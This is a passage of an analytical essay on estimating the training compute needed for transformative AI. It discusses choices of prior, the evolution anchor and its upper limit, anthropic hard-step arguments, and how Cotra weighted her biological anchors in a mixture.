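For the two more recent kinds of evidence, the lower limits nearly agree but the upper limits differ by a factor of two. The observations cannot quite exclude a feedback of zero, which would mean unlimited warming, so they don't bound the upper tail. Annan and Hargreaves cut off S at 10 °C because earlier studies commonly had, though they admitted that any such bound is hard to justify. If they had kept raising the cutoff, the results in the first column would have risen without limit. The half-Cauchy prior has a power-law tail and puts half its probability above 5 °C. Annan and Hargreaves liked it because it doesn't rule out high values and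 because its reciprocal has the same form, so it treats S and λ alike.

Jeffreys's rule gives equivalent priors whichever variable the researcher starts from, but it has been unpopular for estimating climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves object that it gives no probability to possibilities that the observations cannot detect, although failing to see something is no reason to rule it out. *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, criticizes the prior for peaking at a sensitivity of zero, which is implausible and tends to produce low estimates. One commenter thought the real question was what people knew beforehand, and whether anyone had truly believed in a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C.

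More evidence has since made climate estimates less dependent on the prior. Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined physical understanding of the separate feedbacks with historical and prehistoric records. Their range for climate sensitivity (S) was 2.3 to 4.7 °C with a flat prior on the feedbacks and 2.4 to 5.7 °C with a flat prior on S, so the choice of prior moved the upper end by one degree. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*, still list that choice among three main sources of uncertainty. They recommend collecting priors openly from experts, which amounts to giving up on a neutral one. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the prehistoric records, so their forecasts depend far more on their priors.

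The climate scientist Judith Curry went further in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). She thought too little was known to justify any single distribution, and preferred methods that give a lower and an upper bound on each probability. This approach would be honest but not very helpful for forecasting compute. A forecaster who accepts a log-uniform shape, and is sure only that the ceiling is at least 10^41, could say only that 10^36 FLOP has a 0 to 67 per cent chance of being enough.

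A log-uniform prior avoids the problem with S and λ. If C is log-uniform, so are 1/C and every power of C, so a forecaster gets the same result using FLOP per unit of ability or ability per FLOP. But other changes of variable do affect the result.

For compute, the most important choice of description is whether to split the requirement into factors. Suppose the requirement is the size of the network multiplied by the amount of experience the network needs, and the forecaster knows each factor only to within 7.5 orders of magnitude. The product then covers fifteen orders. If she spreads her probability evenly over those fifteen, the middle five get 33 per cent and the lowest one gets 6.7 per cent. If she instead spreads it evenly over the orders of magnitude of each factor, and treats the factors as independent, the distribution of the product is triangular, because more combinations lead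 to the middle than to the ends. The middle five orders then get 56 per cent and the lowest gets 0.9 per cent. For a developer about to cross that lowest order, the estimated chance of success is more than seven times higher under the first description than under the second, although the forecaster knows no more in one case than in the other.

Sherwood and colleagues ran into the same problem when they set a prior on S, which depends on the total feedback, a sum of six parts such as clouds and water vapour. To make that prior flat, they had to assume that the parts tend to offset one another, with a correlation of −0.83 between any one part and the sum of the rest. They had no physical reason to believe this. Likewise, a forecaster who assumes a log-uniform total is also assuming something about how its factors vary together, even if she hasn't thought about it.

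The forecaster might also feel ignorant about how many orders of magnitude of compute remain. If the number is between 1 and 15, she could treat it as equally likely to be between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8. The chance that four or fewer are enough is then 51 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if every number in the range is equally likely. She can't use the argument about units or Jeffreys's rule for a scale to choose between these two assumptions, because both start from the premise that compute itself is the quantity she knows nothing about.

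### Are two end points enough?

Readers of Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued over how much this matters in practice. The post answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had attacked Cotra's method. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that the dispute had always been about whether Cotra chose the right mathematics, not whether Cotra did it correctly.

The example was an estimate of 10^43 operations for reproducing evolution by brute force. The sceptical reader did not see how it could help anyone judge whether some other method would work with 10^30. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times more efficient, but a 10^10-fold saving nearly always means a different kind of algorithm, for which the original estimate is no guide. The sceptic asked what in the argument would have changed if the estimate for evolution had been 10^60.

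A defender of the method replied that the forecast would have changed by a factor of two. With 20 orders of magnitude between present runs and the upper limit, a typical order of magnitude gets about 5 per cent of the probability, and with 40 it gets about 2.5 per cent. The defender endorsed the general rule behind this: if a task is possible with 10^43 operations and impossible with 10^23, and nothing else is known, there is a 50 per cent chance that 10^33 is enough. The sceptic thought this was a wild claim and asked whether it applied to everything. If a weak proof showed that interstellar travel was possible with fuel Y times better than today's, would there be a 50 per cent chance that √Y times better was enough? The defender thought it a good rule of thumb for any number known only to lie between two others, and added that reducing the operations needed from 10^40 to 10^30 is routine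 in areas such as graph problems.

The sceptic also pointed out that this rule would assign a 20 per cent probability to four more orders of magnitude, although brute-force evolution would be hopeless at that scale. Neural networks are a different method and might succeed there, but they might also stop improving with size and never work, by 10^43 or beyond. The defender accepted 20 per cent as a first estimate from this one consideration, but said that forecasters should also weigh others.

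The defender is right that a method known to work at 10^43 sets an upper limit on the requirement, even if that method is useless at 10^27, because the requirement is the least compute that would be enough by any method. The limit doesn't need to show which neural networks will succeed. The sceptic is right that the resulting forecast is weak. An even spread of probability is justified only for someone who knows just the end points, and forecasters also know how neural networks have improved with scale. That evidence bears far more directly on the next few orders of magnitude than a figure for evolution does.

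The defender also made two concessions that limit the rule. First, when asked to compare very large models, the defender said that an unknown number is more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. This is a reason to give later orders of magnitude less probability when the upper end is unknown. Second, for a task possible with 2^(2^100) operations but not with 2^(2^10), a log-uniform spread puts the median near 2^(2^99), but the defender would have guessed nearer 2^(2^50). So even a defender of the log-uniform spread changes variable when the range is wide enough, and has no rule for when to do so.

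In a related online discussion, another critic objected to spreading probability evenly, since each proposed route to advanced AI has its own likely compute requirement. The critic suggested putting a bell curve around each route, including brute-force evolution, and weighting the curves. The forecaster who had used the even spread agreed, calling this a reasonable first pass and noting that Cotra's report does something close to it. But the result can be trusted only as far as the list of routes is complete. A forecaster who suspects that routes are missing can also keep some probability on a broad, even spread, but she then has to decide how much, and where that spread should end.

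## Does evolution set an upper limit?

A forecast that spreads probability evenly over possible compute requirements needs an upper limit, and forecasters usually take it from biology. Natural selection produced human intelligence without design, so developers who could run a search as large as evolution's should be able to find something equally capable, even without understanding intelligence. The computation that evolution used would then be an upper limit on the requirement.

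The idea is older than forecasts of training compute. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared it with flight: birds, bats and insects flew long before engineers built aircraft, so engineers could know that flight was possible. The loose form of the argument, that intelligence can't be too hard a problem for clever people if blind evolution solved it, gives no figure in FLOP. To get one, a forecaster has to estimate how much computation a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the best, would need to match what natural selection did.

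### How Cotra arrived at 10^41 FLOP

The usual figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report. She multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all nervous systems at any one moment.

Animals split from other forms of life about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. She based her estimate of the computation done at each moment on nematodes, a group of tiny worms of which 10^20 to 10^22 are alive today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and she assumed that each worm performs 10^4 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. For 10^21 worms, that gives 10^25 FLOP/s. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. But the human population has been that large only very recently, while tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous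 as they are now. She therefore treated the nematode as the average ancestor, and 10^16 seconds at 10^25 FLOP/s gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

Later discussions sometimes give other figures, such as the 10^43 used by the readers who argued about end points in the previous section. The figure of 10^45 comes from a separate calculation based on sunlight, described below.

Cotra made 10^41 the median of the evolution anchor's distribution, not its maximum, so about half of the anchor's probability lies above it. The distribution is wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. She gave the anchor a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast and reserved another 10 per cent for requirements beyond every anchor. Her overall forecast therefore puts at least 15 per cent of its probability above 10^41.

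### Why she expected less to be enough

Cotra thought 10^41 FLOP or less would very likely be enough. Her main evidence was that AI had already acquired some of the abilities that natural selection favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than one second of evolution at the rate above. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

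Newer models make the contrast sharper. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much computation as the world's nematodes do in a second or two. Grok 4 used about 50 seconds' worth, or a little over three hours' worth in effective FLOP at the faster of the two rates of algorithmic progress given earlier. Language models have a head start because they learn from text written by people, who are a product of evolution. Developers can use that text, so it lowers the amount of computation required. The comparison is weaker evidence about abilities that AI still lacks, since those may be the ones for which evolution used its computation efficiently.

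Cotra also thought a deliberate search could avoid some of nature's waste. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than a search needs. Survival is a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal may die by accident. An artificial environment could test the ability directly.

Her last reason was that experts hardly ever think about runs as large as 10^41 FLOP, so she doubted that even those who were very pessimistic about machine learning could be confident that such a run would fail. It was almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. It would allow a network more than 100 million times larger than those of the time, with far more training data than existing trends suggest it would need.

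These are reasons to centre the anchor below 10^41, as she acknowledged. She left it there partly as a rough allowance for omissions, such as the evolution of cells that came before true neurons. For the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nerves.

### The 10 per cent above every anchor

Cotra reserved 10 per cent of her probability for requirements above the evolution anchor, a figure she chose by judgement rather than calculation. She thought 25 per cent could be defensible and did not see how anyone would defend 50 per cent or more, though she acknowledged that she might be missing an argument.

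She had no way to estimate how much larger the requirement would be in that case. On her chart she drew a placeholder, which she called a "dummy distribution", so that the area under the curve would equal 1, and its position has no meaning. When she calculated dates, she assumed that if the requirement lay in this region, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

This assumption accounts for much of the doubt in her long-range forecast. She gave transformative AI a 78 per cent chance before 2100, and 10 of the remaining 22 points come from the reserved probability. The other 12 come from the chance that the requirement falls within the range of the anchors but nobody can afford to meet it by then. If she had reserved 25 per cent and scaled everything else down to match, the chance before 2100 would have been 65 per cent.

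The assumption is reasonable within her model, where even 10^41 FLOP is barely affordable by the end of the century. According to a summary in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger Meandering Moose, the evolution anchor alone gives an even chance of transformative AI only around 2090. One reason is that the model lets algorithmic progress cut this anchor's requirement by at most a factor of 100,000. Even after the maximum improvement, a training run that needs 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would still need 10^36 FLOP, about two billion times as many as Grok 4 used. If algorithms can improve much more than this, a requirement of 10^43 might also become affordable, and it would matter where the reserved probability lies.

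### Does the world have to be simulated too?

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so simulating evolution requires simulating an environment as well as brains. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which could not have been trained without keeping track of the board. Sempere did not know how much computation the estimate leaves out. The game Minecraft runs on a computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is trivial beside 10^25 FLOP/s, but simulating a whole planet with a detailed atmosphere might be far beyond any supercomputer. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, thought that omitting an extra 10 per cent would not matter given the estimate's imprecision, omitting a factor of 10 would be a mistake, and omitting a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

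The table compares several attempts to put a number on it.

| World | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The computer Minecraft needs, for a billion years | 5 × 10^27 |
| A supercomputer built to simulate the atmosphere, for a billion years | 4 × 10^29 |
| A graphics card for each 10-metre square of the Earth's surface | 5 × 10^40 |
| A modest graphics card for each nematode | 10^48 |
| One FLOP per second for every atom in people, other life and their surroundings | 10^60 |
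| For comparison, the neurons alone | 10^41 |

Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the compute needed for Minecraft and for the atmosphere. Both amounts are negligible, but each is for a single copy of a world with far too little detail or room for 10^21 animals. A reader of Sempere's post suggested the two estimates that use graphics cards. Dividing the planet's 5 × 10^14 square metres into 5 × 10^12 squares and giving each a card of 10^12 FLOP/s would take about half as much compute as the neurons. The reader thought this would be enough to simulate physics in detail, and that each worm did not need its own card. Sempere doubted that the squares could be kept so separate, since animals and objects move between them.

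Other critics said that the compute needed to simulate physics may not fall as fast as the compute needed to train a network, so the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency might not apply to the simulation. The reader accepted that this was possible but thought it would barely affect anyone's forecast, because nobody expects to build AI by rerunning evolution. It would matter to people who rely on 10^41 as a firm limit, but the reader had not known that anyone did.

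The atom count comes from Meandering Moose, who objected to counting only neurons. Counting the brain's computation makes sense for a person's lifetime, because the brain does the learning. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's heart, gut and surroundings affect which DNA survives just as its neurons do. Meandering Moose's post gives a total of 10^70, but its own factors multiply to 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt report.

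Shulman and Bostrom had already considered simulating a world down to the smallest physical detail, and agreed that it would be utterly infeasible. They doubted that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and would probably need much less computation. Cotra likewise expected that running the environment would take much less computation than running the AI being trained in it. That is true of today's language models, whose environment is mostly text.

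These replies are persuasive, but they change what the upper limit is based on. A forecaster who picks the simplest world that could give rise to intelligence is speculating about what evolution might have taken, not measuring what it took. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for such a world and gave up partly for this reason. They also cite Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's report, who thought a rerun of evolution would need simulated bodies with senses and limbs, and a much wider range of brain designs than the network designs of 2020. Lin did not estimate how much compute either would take.

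### A ceiling from sunlight

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil started from the Earth's whole energy supply, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and so avoided having to decide which processes to count. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of space, the Earth's yearly supply would be enough for about 10^47 erasures.

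Erdil then reduced this figure in several steps, which Ahuja and Schmidt list. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than the temperature used for that figure, and the minimum energy rises in proportion to temperature. One FLOP takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 erasures, real physical systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times the minimum energy, and only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went into evolution. That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

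Ahuja and Schmidt thought they could lower Cotra's upper bound of 10^41 FLOP. Most sunlight falls on sea and rock, so they reasoned that an average joule of it must yield less computation than a joule used by a person. They converted the Earth's energy into FLOP at the efficiency of the human body, which gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40, and at the efficiency of the brain alone, which gave 6 × 10^40.

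These totals are much too low for a billion years. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^13 FLOP for each joule the body uses. At that rate, the Earth's energy would support 4 × 10^37 FLOP a year, and evolution would reach 2 × 10^40 FLOP in 500 years. Over a billion years, the same method gives about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, well above Cotra's figure and slightly above Erdil's. The energy figures in Ahuja and Schmidt's report, which they published as an unpolished draft, seem to cover about one year.

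The corrected upper limit is loose because it counts all sunlight as if it had fed thinking animals. It also doesn't cover the energy needed to simulate a world, since simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

### How much could a deliberate search save?

Nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution comes from the nervous systems of nematodes. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the human population was below 10^7 before agriculture. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those people performed at most a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes. Developers who already know how to train large networks would have little reason to repeat the nematodes' part of the search.

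In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo asked what developers could do with 10^35 FLOP. Rerunning evolution with that much compute would require being a million times more efficient than nature, which Kokotajlo thought might be possible. The simulation could start with large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually, which would plausibly reduce the compute needed by one or two orders of magnitude. Large brains could require no extra food, with no skull or birth canal to limit their size, and parents could pass on some of what their brains had learned. The designers could stop wasteful competition, such as over antler size, raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species got stuck. They could also add machines that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles. Dog breeders changed wolves far faster than natural selection would have, and Kokotajlo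 expected breeding for intelligence to be similarly fast.

Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acts on things that developers can ignore, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They thought that avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the compute required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to estimate the reduction. Only one of Kokotajlo's proposals, the advanced starting point, has a figure, so the other four or five orders of magnitude are a guess.

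The starting total is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons and allowed for 10^25 across all animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 FLOP/s in a very crude model to about 10^10 FLOP/s in a very detailed one. Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years would therefore take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end they published is about 1,000 times lower, but it does not follow from the factors they list. Cotra's 10^41 thus assumes a model close to the crudest one, which is probably right for building AI because AI does not need accurate copies of cells.

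### Why one success says little about luck

The argument so far assumes that a second run of evolution would also produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could know that. Because of an observation selection effect, every civilisation that considers the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. If intelligence had not evolved there, no one would be there to consider the question.

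Cotra's 10^41 FLOP estimate covers one successful run of evolution. If that success was a rare accident, a typical rerun would end with no intelligent animals, and developers would need many reruns or a much longer one. The estimate includes no allowance for the extra compute.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that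 your existence is evidence that there are more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn anything about your room, and learning that you are in one of the first ten makes the two equally likely.

With SIA the problem nearly disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so our existence is strong evidence that it does. Even if all other evidence made the lucky-accident theory a trillion trillion times as likely, a believer in SIA should still think it very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if that initially had any chance of being true. Erdil rejects SIA as unjustified.

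The self-sampling assumption (SSA), applied to all evolved intelligent beings, gives the sceptical answer. All of these beings observe that intelligence evolved, so the observation is not evidence of how hard it was to evolve. For that, they need facts about evolution that they were not bound to observe.

### What other clever animals can show

Our ancestors had to evolve brains for us to be here asking the question, but octopuses did not have to become clever. Our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses came to use tools, remember and signal to one another visually. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive rivals who might steal their food. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, are comparable in some respects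 to apes. From such cases, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably did not take extraordinary luck.

This evidence has several gaps. Octopus intelligence may be of a kind that can't develop any further, much as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stretch might be the hard one. Humans wiped out their closest rivals and took over the role of dominant tool-user, which could explain why no other species has reached that level, but it doesn't show that the last stretch was easy.

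All these animals also descend from a common ancestor and evolved on the same planet. Nervous systems evolved only once among their ancestors, and the worm they all descend from may have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which developed in many lines of animals but all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from the common ancestor. The animals could also have shared luck in their environment. A reader of a summary of the paper noted that the largest brains among land animals, relative to body size, hardly grew during the age of the dinosaurs and began to grow only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident that humans do, though octopuses may not.

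### What the timing can show

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that can support life for about 5.5 billion. If intelligence typically took far less time, it would probably have appeared much earlier. If it typically took far longer, it would appear on only a few planets, and on those it would still have to appear while they were habitable. Someone with no prior idea of the typical time should therefore suspect that it is far longer, and that the Earth was lucky.

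The same dates limit how many separate pieces of luck there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks in turn by trial and error, where the average times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among people who finish, the three slowest locks each take about the same time on average, perhaps a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spends longer runs out of time. This would be true even of a lock with an average time of a million years. The time left over is also, on average, about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

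In evolution, a hard step is a change that would normally take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. If there were n hard steps, a planet that completed them all would have a 0.8^n chance of doing so in the first 80 per cent of its habitable lifetime, as the Earth did. For seven steps that chance is 21 per cent, so there were probably not many more than seven. Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck can't have sped up evolution at hundreds or thousands of points, and that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

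Erdil goes further and argues that the change from ape to human was too quick to be a hard step. If hard steps could follow one another that fast, there would have to be around a hundred of them, which does not fit the rest of evolutionary history. But this assumes that the step could begin only once there were apes. The timing does not exclude the possibility that many earlier animals could have taken it, and that the rare change it required took hundreds of millions of years to occur and then happened in our line.

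The timing also can't show how improbable each step was, because very hard steps produce much the same timing as moderately hard ones. A forecaster would need those probabilities to correct the 10^41 figure. Shulman and Bostrom describe a quick dead end that the timing would miss. If the first kind of nervous system to appear usually crowds out all others, and usually can't lead to intelligence, few planets would produce intelligence, but those that did would show nothing unusual in their dates.

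Erdil attempted a correction using Hanson's model of how far apart expanding civilisations must be, given that we see none. The model implies that about one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so a single run would have to be about 10^(20/n) times longer to turn a chance of 1 in 10^20 into a good one.

| Hard steps | Extra computation | Corrected ceiling (FLOP) |
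|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 10^2 | 10^43 |

Having more hard steps makes the correction smaller, because a longer run makes all of them more likely. Hanson's estimates range from 3 to 12 steps. The table probably overstates the problem, since some of the luck may have been in steps such as the origin of life, which AI developers don't have to repeat. With six steps, the typical gap between them would be about 800 million years, longer than the history of nervous systems, so there may have been only one hard step since the first neurons, or none. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes recent research suggesting that the steps were less improbable than Carter supposed, which would shrink the correction further. However, the figure of 10^20 comes from a model, and a much smaller chance per planet would be equally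 consistent with our seeing no signs of life elsewhere.

### How firm the limit is

One critic told Erdil that the evolution anchor deserved no attention because nobody could have used it to predict the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the anchor was meant as an upper limit on the compute AGI requires, and that a decade of scaling had not shown that AGI needs much less than 10^40 FLOP. That defence is fair, but it means the anchor gives no guidance on how far below the limit the requirement lies.

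Evolution sets an upper limit only under two conditions. With 2020 algorithms, 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough to produce human-level intelligence if human intelligence was not a great fluke and if it can evolve in fairly simple surroundings. The evidence for the first condition is good only for the stretch between simple nervous systems and animals like crows. The second seems likely as a matter of common sense, but nobody has tested it.

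A forecaster who wants more margin could move the ceiling to 10^48, which would allow for either a graphics card for every worm or the correction for three hard steps, but not both. With 10 per cent still reserved above the ceiling and a log-uniform spread from 10^26, each order of magnitude would get 4.1 per cent instead of 6, so the chance of success over the next few years would fall by about a third. Keeping the ceiling at 10^41 and reserving 25 per cent, the most that Cotra thought defensible, would give each order of magnitude 5 per cent. No ceiling of this kind can allow for a planet that beat odds of 1 in 10^1000, so the forecaster has to include that possibility in the reserved probability.

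## How should probability be spread below the ceiling?

A forecaster who accepts a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP and reserves 10 per cent of the probability for larger requirements still has to distribute the other 90 per cent. Cotra divided it among her anchors according to how plausible she found each one, rather than spreading it evenly over the orders of magnitude.

### The anchors below evolution

Most of Cotra's anchors start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor multiplies this by a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP, about ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played about 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and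 language that a network has to learn. The adjustment gave a median of 10^27 FLOP, which rose to 10^28 after she removed the values that past training runs made implausible. She still gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because many companies could already afford a run not much larger than AlphaStar's, and none had produced anything transformative.

Three more anchors assume an ordinary neural network a little larger than a brain. For these she estimated the training compute T as

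T = F × H × K × P^0.8,

where F is the compute the network uses for each second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The product K × P^0.8, with K about 1,700, is the number of horizon-long stretches of experience the network needs. The exponent comes from measurements of how the need for data grows with the size of a network.

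Cotra's example was a network that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network sized between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP for each second of experience. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10^10 hours of play, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Nobody had much reason to spend that much on a network that plays video games, so the lack of such a system did not show that the method fails.

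For a transformative model she centred F on 10^16 FLOP and P on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. She gave every quantity a range and simulated the result, so her medians do not come from multiplying these central values. The three anchors differ only in the horizon:

- short, from 1 second to 17 minutes
- medium, from 17 minutes to 12 days
- long, from 12 days to 32 years

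The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. If they can't, they would have to train a network to learn well. Natural selection did something similar by comparing animals over generations that lasted months or years, and it may take as long to tell which of two networks learns better.

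There are several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a step that they expect to pay off later, as parents do with homework. Researchers can chain short steps together, as with the essay written sentence by sentence. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the strategy game DOTA played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty minutes. Cotra thought such methods could plausibly cut the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, so she gave the medium anchor the most weight. Cutting it by five or six orders of magnitude would lead to the short anchor.

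The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, not over the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that grows out of so few parameters, because they would probably have to understand how genes build a brain. She found the anchor more useful as a guess at how much long-horizon experience an ordinary network needs. She also saw evidence against it, because on its assumptions the game-learning network would have cost only two or three million dollars, yet researchers had tried and failed to build such systems.

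| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | none | 10% | 100% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She first decided that there was an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon anchor, or less compute, would be enough, then divided that 80 per cent among the five anchors. She could see how someone else might put the chance at one third.

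### Why a mixture is not an average

When several people measure the same table, averaging their results makes the errors partly cancel. Cotra's anchors are rival accounts of what AI training resembles, and at most one of them is right. Averaging the exponents of the lifetime and evolution anchors would give about 10^34.5 FLOP, a figure that neither account supports. She therefore combined them as a mixture, in which the probability that an amount x is enough is

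P(C ≤ x) = w₁P₁(C ≤ x) + w₂P₂(C ≤ x) + …,

where each w is an anchor's weight and each P is the probability under that anchor alone.

Disagreement among the anchors widens a mixture but not an average. Suppose each of the six anchors has an error of three orders of magnitude. If they were independent measurements of one quantity, their average would have an error of about 1.2 orders. In a mixture with Cotra's weights, the standard deviation is about 4.6 orders, because the distance between the anchors adds to the error of each. Adding a seventh anchor would narrow the average but could easily widen the mixture. In a mixture, a forecaster who learns that AI training is nothing like a child's upbringing should move weight from the lifetime anchor to the others.

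If we again assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude for every anchor, we can compare the mixture with an even spread. The figures are illustrative, because Cotra's actual curves vary in width and exclude low values.

| Amount (FLOP) | Chance it is enough, mixture | Chance it is enough, log-uniform from 10^26 to 10^41 with 10% above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 10% | 18% |
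| 10^32 | 27% | 36% |
| 10^35 | 50% | 54% |
| 10^38 | 70% | 72% |
| 10^41 | 82% | 90% |

The two columns are close. If 10^29 FLOP turns out not to be enough, the chance that six more orders of magnitude will be enough is 44 per cent in both. With these weights, the work on brains, genomes and horizons leads to nearly the same forecast for the next several orders of magnitude as knowing only the two ends of the range.

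The anchors matter more for a forecaster with a strong view about which is right. If she moved the 15 percentage points on long horizons to short ones, that 44 per cent would become 55. The dispute over horizons therefore matters more than the neuroscience, as Cotra thought.

The six accounts in the mixture are also less diverse than they appear. Five use the same estimate of the brain's speed, and four of those also use the same rule for how much experience a network needs. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the lifetime anchor rises by one order of magnitude and the three neural network anchors by nearly two, because a bigger network also needs more experience. An error in the speed estimate would shift most of the distribution in the same direction.

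### What could anyone build with 10^35 FLOP?

Cotra's median is near 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times the training compute of GPT-3 or AlphaStar. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, by Kokotajlo, imagines that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as in our world, and AI laboratories run everything at the new scale. Kokotajlo asks how likely transformative AI would then be by the end of 2020. The answer is the probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms, so it can be compared directly with Cotra's 50 per cent.

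Kokotajlo sketched five projects:

- **A giant game-player.** Developers enlarge AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on all 30,000 games in an online store, and then on predicting text and video. The games alone take 10^34 FLOP.
- **A giant language model.** Developers train a network of 10^17 parameters on the world's text, audio and video, again for about 10^34 FLOP. They build 50,000 different "bureaucracies" in which copies of the model divide up tasks and check one another's work, then breed the best of these for 50,000 generations.
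- **A rerun of evolution**, made a million times cheaper by the shortcuts described in the previous section.
- **Automated engineering.** Programs generate thousands of designs for rockets or molecules and test them in simulations a million times more detailed than today's.
- **Simulated brains.** A simulation of every neuron in a human brain costs about 10^17 FLOP/s, so a simulated year costs about 10^25 FLOP. Researchers could run 100,000 variants for a year each, keep what works, and repeat this 100,000 times.

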